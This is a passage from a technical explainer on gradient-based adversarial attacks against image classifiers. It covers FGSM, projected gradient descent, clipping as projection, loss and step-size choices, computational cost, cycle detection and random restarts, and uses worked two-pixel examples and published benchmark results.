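For the Gaussian gradient above, the cosine between the gradient and its sign is 0.798, an angle of 37 degrees. On a linear loss, a step of the same length along the gradient would increase the loss 25% more than the sign step, but it would change about 32% of the pixel values by more than ε. After clipping, it increases the loss 14% less than the sign step, which gives the largest increase possible within the box on a linear loss.

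The objection is stronger for attacks that take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each one. The proof shows only that a sign step is the best move among those that change no value by more than the step size. *Adversarial flows* (2024) makes the same point geometrically, describing sign steps as normalised gradient steps with distance measured in the l-infinity norm. In a repeated attack, however, the attacker chooses the step size, rather than the threat model imposing it as a limit.

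Repeated sign steps can fail to reach the maximum even on easy problems. For example, $-|a - b| - \tfrac{1}{2}|a + b|$ has its peak at $a = b = 0$. Whenever $a$ and $b$ differ and their sum is positive, the sign step raises the smaller number and lowers the larger one by the same amount. The sum stays the same, so the search can't reach the peak unless the two numbers happen to become exactly equal along the way. A raw gradient step would lower the larger number by more than it raises the smaller one, so the sum would shrink. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) raises this lack of guaranteed convergence as a theoretical problem. It shows that the sign step amounts to a gradient step in which each value has its own step size, set by the current gradient alone, and proposes setting the step sizes from the accumulated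 past gradients instead.

According to Mądry and colleagues, a practical reason for using the sign is that it makes the step size easier to choose. Raw gradients vary greatly in size. In the cat example the multiplier on the cat logit was −0.295, but if the network had given the cat a probability of 0.999, the multiplier would have been −0.001. With raw gradients, a step size that suits the first image would hardly move the second, whereas a sign step moves both equally far.

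Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared three attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. The first was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated sign steps and returns to the attack set after each. The second replaced the sign with the raw gradient. The third, raw gradient descent (RGD), also used the raw gradient, but it kept a running total of the changes and clipped that total only at the end. It still computed each gradient at the clipped image. The total therefore preserves how far earlier gradients pushed a value past its limit, which clipping at every step would erase. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

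| Update | Robust accuracy after 7 steps | Values at ±ε after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, clipped at every step | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped at every step | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient, unclipped total (RGD) | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Removing the sign without changing anything else made the attack weaker, and many pixel values stayed close to where they had started. RGD was slightly stronger than the sign attack although it pushed fewer values to the limit, so an attack's strength doesn't depend only on reaching the corners of the box.

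Yang and colleagues tuned the step size for each method, trying values from 0.2ε to 2ε for the sign steps and from 1 to 30,000 or more for the raw gradients. The sign attack began at a random point and the other two at the original image, but swapping the starts changed the results by less than 0.2 points.

The pattern held on other networks. In 19 comparisons across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, RGD beat the sign attack 17 times and tied twice, but the median difference was only 0.33 points and the largest was 1.15. The gap shrank as the number of steps grew. When Yang and colleagues used RGD for the first two steps of a 100-step attack from AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell by at most another 0.33 points. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, reports that RGD consistently outperforms PGD, which is true of these tests but doesn't show how small the margin is.

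The differences were larger in adversarial training. Networks trained on RGD examples were 1.7 to 16.8 percentage points more accurate under a ten-step PGD attack than networks trained on PGD examples. But some of the baselines look weak. One PGD-trained ResNet had only 29.32% accuracy, while the wide network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% under 20 steps.

Gradient magnitudes seem to matter most when the attacker builds an image on one network to fool another. Cheng and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers in ten steps with a budget of 16 levels. Against the network that supplied the gradients, the sign attack and the rescaled raw gradients both succeeded on nearly every image, so those results don't show which is better. When images built on Inception V3 were tested on Inception V4, the sign attack succeeded 29.4% of the time, raw gradients rescaled to the same length 41.9%, and a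 version with a tuned scale 48.7%. At the tuned scale, about 55% of the pixel values moved at least as far per step as they would have under the sign attack, so the most successful version was still fairly close to a sign step for much of the image.

The sign step is still standard despite these results. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) defines both FGSM and PGD with it. For a white-box evaluation with many steps, the evidence gives little reason to replace it.

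### Where a single step fails

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every value by the full budget. If the loss is curved, the gradient may be quite different at the new point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best attack. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) strongly discourage using it for either attack or defence, because it works only if the gradient at one point predicts the loss throughout the neighbourhood. In experiments with PGD, Mądry and colleagues found adversarial examples in directions where the original gradient predicted a lower loss.

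They also trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and tested each version at 8/255:

| Training images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples would look almost perfectly robust if it were tested only with FGSM, but an attack that took seven smaller steps within the same budget made it misclassify every test image.

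Its 95.1% accuracy was suspicious even without the PGD result, because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, which was only 90.3%. Mądry and colleagues attribute the result to label leaking. FGSM produces a very restricted set of images, and the network can learn to recognise them. The attack uses the correct label to compute its changes, so the network can infer the label from their pattern, much as all the 3s in the logistic regression example received one pattern and all the 7s its opposite. Later researchers studied a sudden form of this failure during training, called catastrophic overfitting.

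The problem depends on the budget ε. Mądry and colleagues found that at smaller values of ε, the loss was often close enough to linear across the box for FGSM and PGD to produce similar images, which made FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

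## Projected gradient descent step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small sign steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so unlike FGSM, it can change direction where the loss surface curves.

### The algorithm

The attacker first picks a step size α (alpha), usually smaller than the budget ε, and a number of steps $T$. For an original image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack then runs as follows:

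1. Start at $x^0 = x$, or at a randomly drawn point of the attack set.
2. Run the network on the current image $x^t$ and compute the input gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)$.
3. Raise every value with a positive slope by α and lower every value with a negative slope by α.
4. Clip to the l-infinity ball: move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to exactly ε away.
5. Clip to the pixel range: move any value below 0 up to 0, and any value above 1 down to 1. The result is $x^{t+1}$.
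6. Repeat from step 2 until the attack has taken $T$ steps.
7. Return the best image visited, which is one that the network mislabels if there is one, and otherwise the one with the highest loss.

Papers usually compress steps 2 to 5 into one line:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here Π is the projection onto the attack set. The image after each step satisfies both limits, so the attacker can test it as an adversarial example.

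The word "descent" is confusing because the attack increases the loss $L$. Optimisation theory usually states problems as minimisation, and maximising $L$ is the same as minimising $-L$, so Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function". "Projected gradient ascent" would describe the same procedure. "Gradient" is also imprecise, since the l-infinity version uses only the gradient's signs.

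### Why clipping is the exact projection

To project a point $v$ onto a set is to replace it with the nearest point of that set. Finding this point can be an optimisation problem of its own, but for a box it takes one comparison per limit. Suppose the $i$-th value must lie between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The squared straight-line distance from $v$ to a point $z$ of the box is

$$\sum_i (z_i - v_i)^2.$$

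Each term contains only one value of $z$, and the box limits each value independently, so it is enough to minimise the terms one at a time. If $v_i$ is inside its interval, $z_i = v_i$ makes the term zero. If $v_i$ is above $u_i$, the closest allowed value is $u_i$, and if it is below $l_i$, the closest is $l_i$. The nearest point is therefore

$$z_i = \min(u_i, \max(l_i, v_i)),$$

which is clipping. Any other point of the box makes at least one term larger, so the nearest point is unique.

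For the attack set, $l_i = \max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$ and $u_i = \min(1, x_i + \varepsilon)$. The algorithm clips twice instead of using these combined limits, but it ends up at the same point:

- If $v_i$ exceeds $x_i + \varepsilon$, the first clip lowers it to $x_i + \varepsilon$, and the second lowers it further to 1 if $x_i + \varepsilon$ is above 1. Either way it ends at $u_i$.
- If $v_i$ is within ε of the original but above 1, the first clip does nothing and the second moves it to 1. Since $x_i + \varepsilon$ is at least $v_i$, it is also above 1, so $u_i$ is 1.
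- Values that are too low work the same way in reverse, and a value that satisfies both limits doesn't move.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* writes both clips as one formula on the scale from 0 to 255, where $X$ is the original value and $X'$ the value after the step:

$$\min\{255,\; X + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X - \varepsilon,\; X'\}\}$$

With an l2 ball, clipping to the ball and then to the pixel range still produces a legal image, but it isn't always the nearest one.

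### An example with two pixels

Take an image with two values, $a = 0.50$ and $b = 0.02$, and a budget of 0.10. The attack set allows $a$ to range from 0.40 to 0.60 and $b$ from 0 to 0.12. Suppose the loss is

$$L = b - 10(a - 0.53)^2$$

and the network mislabels the image whenever the loss exceeds 0.10. (A cross-entropy loss could never be negative, as this one can, but that doesn't matter here.) The slope is $-20(a - 0.53)$ for $a$ and always 1 for $b$. The highest loss in the box is 0.120, at (0.53, 0.12).

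At the original image both slopes are positive, so FGSM raises both values by the full budget and arrives at (0.60, 0.12). The loss there is 0.12 − 10 × 0.07² = 0.071, and the attack fails. Raising $b$ by the full budget was correct, but the same step took $a$ well past its best value of 0.53.

PGD with a step size of 0.04, starting from the original image, does better:

| Step | $a$ | $b$ | Loss | Network's label |
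|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.011 | correct |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.059 | correct |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.091 | correct |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.119 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.111 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.119 | wrong |

The first step takes $a$ slightly past 0.53, so the slope in $a$ turns negative and the second step takes it back. In the third step $b$ would reach 0.14, and clipping returns it to 0.12. From then on $b$ stays at its limit while $a$ alternates between 0.54 and 0.50. $a$ can't settle at 0.53 because every sign step has the same length, however close the peak is.

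Other step sizes give quite different searches from the same starting point:

| Step size α | Where the search ends up | Loss there | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $a$ alternates between 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.071 and −0.049 | never |
| 0.10 | $a$ alternates between 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.071 and 0.111 | step 2 |
| 0.04 | $a$ alternates between 0.54 and 0.50 | 0.119 and 0.111 | step 3 |
| 0.02 | $a$ alternates between 0.52 and 0.54 | 0.119 at both | step 5 |
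| 0.01 | settles at $a$ = 0.53 | 0.120 | step 9 |

Smaller steps get closer to the peak but take longer to get there. With a step size of 0.01, an attack that stopped after seven steps would have raised $b$ only to 0.09 and failed, while with a step size of 0.20, no number of steps would be enough.

The row for 0.10 shows why the attack should keep the best point it finds. The search reaches an adversarial example at every even step and leaves it at the next, so an implementation that returned only the last image would report success after ten steps and failure after eleven.

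To choose the best image, an attack should first check whether the model misclassifies each one, and use the cross-entropy loss only to compare images with the same outcome. A correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one, as in the cat example, so an attack that kept only the highest-loss image could discard a success.

### From the basic iterative method to PGD

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described the repeated sign step as a straightforward extension of FGSM and called it the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image, changes each value by one brightness level per step, and clips after every step. For a budget of ε levels, it takes the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 10 steps at a budget of 8 and 20 at a budget of 16. They chose this number heuristically to let a value reach its limit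 with a few steps to spare, while keeping the computation manageable.

They ran the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At budgets below 48 levels, it fooled the network more often than FGSM did, and with finer changes. The paper was mainly about whether adversarial images still work after someone prints and photographs them. But FGSM images survived this best and those from a targeted iterative attack survived it worst, according to a later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The same three researchers reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that iterative examples were also somewhat less likely to fool a second network, and they recommended single-step attacks for black-box use.

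The iterative method was much stronger than the single-step attack when the attacker had the network's weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* trained an ImageNet network on single-step examples. At a budget of 16 levels, the network kept 73.9% accuracy under a single-step attack, but 23.2% under the basic iterative method and 1.5% under the targeted iterative attack. An ordinarily trained network kept 25.9% and 0.7% under the two iterative attacks, so single-step training gave almost no protection against them. The researchers also tried training on iterative examples, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that much larger models might be needed.

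Mądry and colleagues adopted the update rule almost unchanged. An earlier version of their paper called the attack FGSM$^k$ and cited *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* for it. Their main additions were to derive the attack from the inner maximisation of the training problem, which made it one case of a standard method for constrained optimisation, and to start the search at a random point. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which documents a widely used software package, describes their method as the basic iterative method applied to randomly chosen starting points.

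Mądry and colleagues also showed that training on iterative examples could work. Some of their evidence supports the guess about model size. When they trained very small networks against PGD, some learned nothing and gave every image the same label. But the two groups' experiments differed in more than model size. Kurakin and colleagues used ImageNet, budgets of up to 16 levels, and batches in which only half the images were adversarial, while Mądry and colleagues used smaller images and trained only on adversarial examples. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most.

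### Targeted attacks

The algorithm above is untargeted. As with FGSM, the targeted version uses the loss for a chosen wrong label $c$ and subtracts the step, and the clipping stays the same:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, c))\big)$$

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the iterative targeted version because untargeted errors on ImageNet can be uninteresting. The dataset has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another. They targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for the original image, which leads to errors such as mistaking a dog for an airplane.

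An untargeted search doesn't always find more errors than a targeted one, even though its task is never harder. In the ImageNet results above, the targeted attack left far fewer correct labels than the untargeted one. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 40-step attacks reduced accuracy to 92.7% when targeted and 93.2% when untargeted. An untargeted search follows whichever slope is steepest at the start, and it may get stuck there even when a different wrong class was within reach. The attacker can guard against this by running a targeted attack for every wrong class, which takes nine times the computation on CIFAR-10 and 999 times on ImageNet.

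### Which loss to maximise

PGD works with any loss that has a gradient. Cross-entropy is the usual choice. The main alternative is the logit margin, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$M = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

In the cat example, the margin was 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0 before the change and 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 after it. The margin is positive exactly when the network is wrong, so if the search finds any misclassified input, the input with the highest margin is misclassified. This is not always true of the input with the highest cross-entropy.

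The margin also avoids a numerical problem. The cross-entropy gradient multiplies the correct logit's gradient by $p_y - 1$. If the correct class leads by 20 logits, $p_y$ differs from 1 by about two billionths. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1, so the multiplier becomes 0 and the correct logit no longer contributes to the gradient. At a lead of somewhat over 100, the other multipliers also round to 0 and the sign step leaves the input unchanged. The margin's multipliers are always 1 and −1, but the margin includes only one rival class at a time, and the leading rival can change from step to step.

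The margin comes from the attacks of Carlini and Wagner. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, give the targeted form, which the attacker minimises:

$$f(x, c) = \max\Big\{\max_{j \neq c} z_j - z_c,\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

The constant κ (kappa) sets how far the target class must lead the other classes before the loss stops falling. A larger lead helps when the attacker builds an image on one network to fool another. Sharma and Chen used Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack to build images on undefended MNIST networks, then tested them on Mądry and colleagues' network. Targeted success rose from 1.1% at κ = 10 to 92.9% at κ = 50, but the average l2 change also rose, from 2.5 to 8.0. These attacks did not enforce the l-infinity budget.

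Within the budget, the choice between these two losses made little difference to the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks. On MNIST, accuracy after 40 steps was 93.2% with cross-entropy and 94.0% with the margin. On CIFAR-10, it was 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy and 46.8% after 30 steps with the margin. These results give no evidence that either network had the extreme logits that would give the margin an advantage. Later work proposed other losses for networks with such logits.

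A poor choice of loss can ruin the evaluation. Khan and colleagues trained their networks with an extra penalty for reacting strongly to small input changes. In preliminary experiments, they mistakenly let the attack maximise the whole training loss, including the penalty, and the networks looked much more robust than they were. The penalty plays no part in choosing the label, so an attack wastes steps by raising it.

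### Step sizes and numbers of steps

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they trained against 7 steps of 2/255 and used 20 steps of the same size for their hardest test. They report that other settings didn't lower CIFAR-10 accuracy significantly. On MNIST, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%.

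A value can travel at most the step size times the number of steps. If this distance is less than ε, the attack can't use the whole budget. For example, ten steps of half a level can move a value at most five levels, even if the paper states a budget of eight. A value that starts at the original image can reach either limit by traveling ε, but a random start may put it at one end of its interval when its best position is at the other end, 2ε away. For this reason Sharma and Chen, who always took 40 steps, used a step size of ε/40 from the original image and 2ε/40 from a random start.

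The later version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues includes a rule that allows for this. For tests at many different budgets they took 100 steps and set the step size to 2.5ε/100. In general form:

$$\alpha = \frac{2.5\,\varepsilon}{T}$$

The total distance traveled is then 2.5ε, which is enough to reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it.

The rule is still in use. Khan and colleagues applied it in 2026, with 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, defaults to 10 steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255, which is the step size the rule gives.

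| Settings | Budget ε | Steps | Step size | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial examples in the physical world* | 16 levels | 20 | 1 level | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8 levels | 7 | 2 levels | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 hardest test | 8 levels | 20 | 2 levels | 5ε |
| Torchattacks default | 8 levels | 10 | 2 levels | 2.5ε |
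| Khan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 20 | 1 level | 2.5ε |

In the MNIST setting, 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by up to 0.4, or 1.33ε. That is less than the 2ε needed to cross the full interval from a random start at one end, but nearly every MNIST pixel is close to black or white and so has a smaller range. A black pixel, for example, can only move between 0 and 0.3.

The search can fail even when the steps can cover enough distance. The rule makes the steps smaller as their number grows, so adding steps allows finer movement near a peak. If the step size stays fixed, as in the hardest CIFAR-10 test, adding steps only allows more corrections of the same coarse size. In the two-pixel example, a hundred more steps of 0.04 would not have raised the loss above 0.119.

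### The cost in forward and backward passes

Each step needs one forward pass, which runs the network on the current image, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Everything else takes little compute by comparison. Checking the predicted label adds almost no compute because the next step's forward pass produces it anyway, except for the last image, which needs its own forward pass.

A 20-step attack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes up to 200,000 forward and backward passes. Adversarial training runs the attack on every batch. With a 7-step attack, each weight update needs seven forward and backward passes to build the images and one more to learn from them, so training takes about eight times as long as usual.

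Evaluations can use far more steps. A 1,000-step attack on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes up to 50 million forward passes and as many backward passes, the same number as training for about 39 epochs (complete runs through the 1.28 million training images). *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,000 steps or more as the long-standing recommendation and looks for ways to avoid most of them.

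Part of the waste is easy to remove by stopping each attack once it succeeds. On the twelve defended networks that Doldo and colleagues tested, successful attacks took a median of two or three steps. Yet the standard PGD implementations in three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, don't check for success along the way and always complete the full run.

Images that resist the attack take more computation, since an ordinary run has to use all its steps before it counts as a failure. Doldo and colleagues noticed that many of these runs keep returning to the same points. After step 3, for example, the two-pixel search moves from (0.54, 0.12) to (0.50, 0.12) and back again. Their method records every point and stops the search as soon as one repeats.

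Stopping when the search returns to an earlier point can't change the result. With a fixed step size, the next point depends only on the current one, so the search would only revisit the points that followed it the first time. The attack has already checked those images and found no error among them. This argument fails if the attack uses momentum, which carries information from earlier steps, or if the network behaves randomly.

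A fixed step size also helps to explain why searches return to exactly the same point. Doldo and colleagues started from the original image and used steps of ε/4, so each value has only nine possible positions away from the ends of the pixel range. A CIFAR-10 image still has $9^{3072}$ possible combinations, far too many for repeats to happen by chance. But a value whose slope keeps its sign soon reaches its limit and stays there, and the remaining values can flip back and forth as $a$ does in the example. All the cycles they observed were on the boundary of the ball. Many had length two, and longer cycles were more common on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet.

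Storing a thousand full images per search would take a lot of memory, so the method stores a short fingerprint of each. In the fast version, the fingerprint is the dot product of the change to the image and a fixed random vector. Two different changes could produce the same number and end a search too soon, so the guarantee is strict only for exact comparisons. In the experiments, robust accuracy was identical to two decimal places with and without cycle detection on all twelve networks.

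The savings depended heavily on the network. With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, cycle detection reduced the total number of steps as follows:

| Dataset | Reduction for each network |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42%, 90%, 91%, 91%, 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2%, 2%, 96%, 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46%, 95%, 96% |

For one ImageNet network, the total number of steps fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. Both figures already include stopping at the first success, so the saving over a library that always runs to the end would be somewhat larger. In most cases, running time fell nearly as much as the step count. On the two CIFAR-100 networks with almost no saving, most searches on resistant images never returned to an earlier point within 1,000 steps, and the bookkeeping made the attack up to 2% slower. With a limit of 100 steps, attacks on several networks still took 20% to 60% fewer steps. An evaluator can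 also use the saved steps for new random starts.

If the search enters a cycle, it will never succeed, but the image may still have an adversarial example. Suppose the network in the two-pixel example made an error only when the loss exceeded 0.1195. PGD with steps of 0.04 would alternate between losses of 0.119 and 0.111, and cycle detection would correctly stop it at step 5. But the point (0.53, 0.12) would be adversarial, with a loss of 0.120, and the same attack with steps of 0.01 reaches it in ten steps. Some later attacks therefore shrink the step size when the search stops making progress.

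## Random starting points and restarts

Projected gradient descent from the original image follows the same path every time, because the gradient at each point determines the next step. If that path misses an adversarial example, running the attack again won't help. Most implementations therefore start at a random point in the attack set, and thorough evaluations repeat the search from several such points.

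### Drawing a start and counting the results

A random start adds an independent random number to each pixel value,

$$x^0_i = x_i + u_i, \quad u_i \text{ uniform between } -\varepsilon \text{ and } \varepsilon,$$

and then clips the result to the pixel range. Since the l-infinity ball is a cube, drawing the values separately gives a uniform point of the whole cube. Clipping distorts this a little. A black pixel, for instance, starts at exactly 0 half the time.

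A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random starting point. The attack succeeds on an image if any run does, so the reported robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly in every run. Averaging the accuracy over runs can give a much higher number. For example, if one run fools the network on half the images and a second run fools it on the other half, the average accuracy is 50%, but the robust accuracy is 0%.

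*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) used the usual procedure of 20 steps from a uniform random start, with three restarts, and kept the worst result for each image. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) first averaged attack success over several runs, then reran the attack from three random starts per image. Success rates rose on all four datasets, but the paper's main comparison, between ordinary transformers and a variant with a different attention mechanism, had the same outcome.

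"Restart" has another meaning in Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), Auto-PGD goes back to the best point found so far whenever it halves its step size, without a new random draw.

Researchers use random starts for three purposes. First, the gradient at the original image may be misleading, and a random step then moves the search to a better point. Second, the loss may have several local maxima in the box, and different starts can lead to different ones. Third, in adversarial training, a new start varies the examples the network learns from. Exploring local maxima takes many runs per image, but training doesn't. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting within a batch, because the attack draws a new start the next time training reaches the same image.

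### A random step before FGSM

Tramèr and colleagues introduced a single-step attack that first moves away from the image at random:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\text{sign}(n), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y))$$

Here $n$ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, so the first step raises or lowers each value by α with equal probability. The attack then computes its only gradient at the new point and uses it to take a second step of size ε − α. The two steps together can't move any value by more than ε.

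They designed it after examining an ImageNet network, Inception v3, that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step examples. Close to the image, the loss curved so sharply that the gradient was a poor guide to the loss in the surrounding box. One step reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found on this network, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. The network trained on single-step examples also had larger gradients, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10, so flatness doesn't explain the difference.

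The table gives error rates at a budget of 16 levels, with half the budget used for the random step. All three attacks targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and any wrong label counted as an error.

| ImageNet network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
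| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random step followed by one gradient step fooled the network more often than two gradient steps did. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this network's gradients near the image were worse attack directions than random ones. The result was less extreme for the other adversarially trained network. The random step also made the resulting images less likely to fool a second network, so it is a poor choice for an attacker without access to the weights.

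A random step isn't always an improvement. Mądry and colleagues tried it on six CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and here lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Network | Training images | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Unaltered | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Simple | FGSM examples | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| Simple | PGD examples | 51.7% | 55.9% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 32.7% | 25.1% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 95.1% | 95.0% |
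| Wide | PGD examples | 56.1% | 60.3% |

The random step strengthened the attack on ordinarily trained networks and weakened it on PGD-trained ones, probably because it can improve the gradient but uses up part of the budget. When the random step uses half the budget, the gradient step either adds to it, moving the input value a full ε from the original, or cancels it, returning the value to where it began. On average, the random step doesn't change a linear loss, so the attack raises that loss by half as much as FGSM would.

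The random step is worth taking only if the gradient at the new point is much better than the gradient at the original image. Suppose that every pixel value matters equally and has one correct direction. If the gradient at the original image gets 55% of the directions right, FGSM makes a net gain of 55 − 45, or 10% of the maximum. If the gradient after the random step gets 65% right, the net gain is 30%, halved to 15%, so the random-step attack does better than FGSM. But if both gradients get 90% right, FGSM gains 80% and the random-step attack only 40%. PGD training tends to make the loss smoother, which would put those networks closer to the 90% case.

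The random step weakened the attack less than this argument predicts. The simple PGD-trained network had a clean accuracy of 79.4%, which FGSM lowered by 27.7 points. If accuracy fell evenly with attack strength, an attack of half the strength would have lowered it by about 14 points, to about 65.5%. The measured accuracy was 55.9%. Either the random step used less than half the budget, or the better gradient made up for part of the lost strength.

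The two FGSM-trained networks are more worrying, because PGD reduced their accuracy to 0.0% but an attack that takes a random step before FGSM hardly affected them. A network that resists the random-step attack may therefore still have no robustness.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, also found that a random step made FGSM weaker, and left the step out. They trained their networks with Gaussian noise and without adversarial examples.

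### Why the steps must span 2ε

A random start can leave a value almost 2ε from the face of the cube it should reach, so the steps together must cover at least 2ε.

The seven steps of 2/255 that Mądry and colleagues used in CIFAR-10 training cover 14/255, while the cube is 16/255 wide. Suppose a value should end at +8 levels. It can do so from any start above −6, but not from a start between −8 and −6. Those two levels make up 2/16 of the width, so one value in eight starts too far away, or about 384 of the 3,072 values in an image. (The true number is somewhat lower, because the pixel range shortens some intervals.)

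The damage is small. The values that fall short do so by one level on average, and averaging over all the values gives a shortfall of an eighth of a level out of eight. On a linear loss the attack still achieves 98.4% of the maximum gain. In general, if the steps cover a total distance $D$ of at most 2ε, the expected share of the maximum gain on a linear loss is

$$1 - \frac{(2\varepsilon - D)^2}{4\varepsilon^2}.$$

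With four steps of two levels, $D$ equals ε and the share drops to 75%. The same steps from the original image would reach 100%. A random start can therefore weaken a short attack, even though it requires no extra gradient computations.

The steps must be able to cover at least 2ε in total, and may need to cover more, because on a curved loss a value may first move the wrong way and have to come back.

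### The probability that restarts succeed

Let $p$ be the probability that one run from a random start finds an error on a particular image. Geometrically, if clipping is ignored, $p$ is the share of the cube's volume from which the search ends in success. One run fails with probability $1 - p$. The starts are independent, so $R$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^R$, and at least one succeeds with probability

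$$1 - (1-p)^R.$$

Suppose that only one pixel value matters and that it can move eight levels either way. The loss has a low peak at −8, a high peak at +8 and its lowest point at +5. A search with small steps from the original image climbs to the low peak. The search reaches the high peak only if it starts to the right of +5, which a uniform random start does with probability 3/16. If the network errs only at the high peak, $p$ is 3/16, and at least one of 20 runs succeeds with probability 98.4%.

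With thousands of values, $p$ can be far smaller. If ten values each had to start in the correct half of their interval, $p$ would be 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

| $p$ for the image | 1 run | 20 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 64.2% | about 100% | about 100% |
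| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9999% | about 100% | about 100% |

If each run independently finds an adversarial example for an image with probability $p$, twenty runs will almost certainly find one when $p = 0.5$, but have only about a 2% chance when $p = 0.001$. When $p = 0$, restarts never succeed, even if an adversarial example exists. Run $R+1$ raises the overall chance of success by $p(1-p)^R$, which is largest when $p = 1/(R+1)$. The 21st run therefore helps most on images with $p$ near 5%, and the 10,001st on images with $p$ near 0.01%.

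The formula applies to one image at a time, and using an average $p$ gives badly wrong answers. A 40-step run on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues left 93.2% accuracy. If every image had the same $p$ of 6.8%, 20 runs would leave about 24% accuracy. The measured accuracy after 20 runs was 90.4%, which means that most images were misclassified either in nearly every run or in hardly any.

A few failed runs do not put a tight limit on $p$. At the 95% confidence level, 20 failures are compatible with any $p$ up to about 14%, and 10,000 failures with any $p$ up to about 0.03%. These failures also provide little evidence about the value of $p$ for a different step size or loss function.

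### What restarts have uncovered

On the same MNIST network, accuracy was 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps, compared with 91.8% after one run. Increasing a single run from 40 to 100 steps used 60 more gradients per image and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Going from one 40-step run to 20 used up to 760 more gradients per image and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, so it made sense to add steps first for this network.

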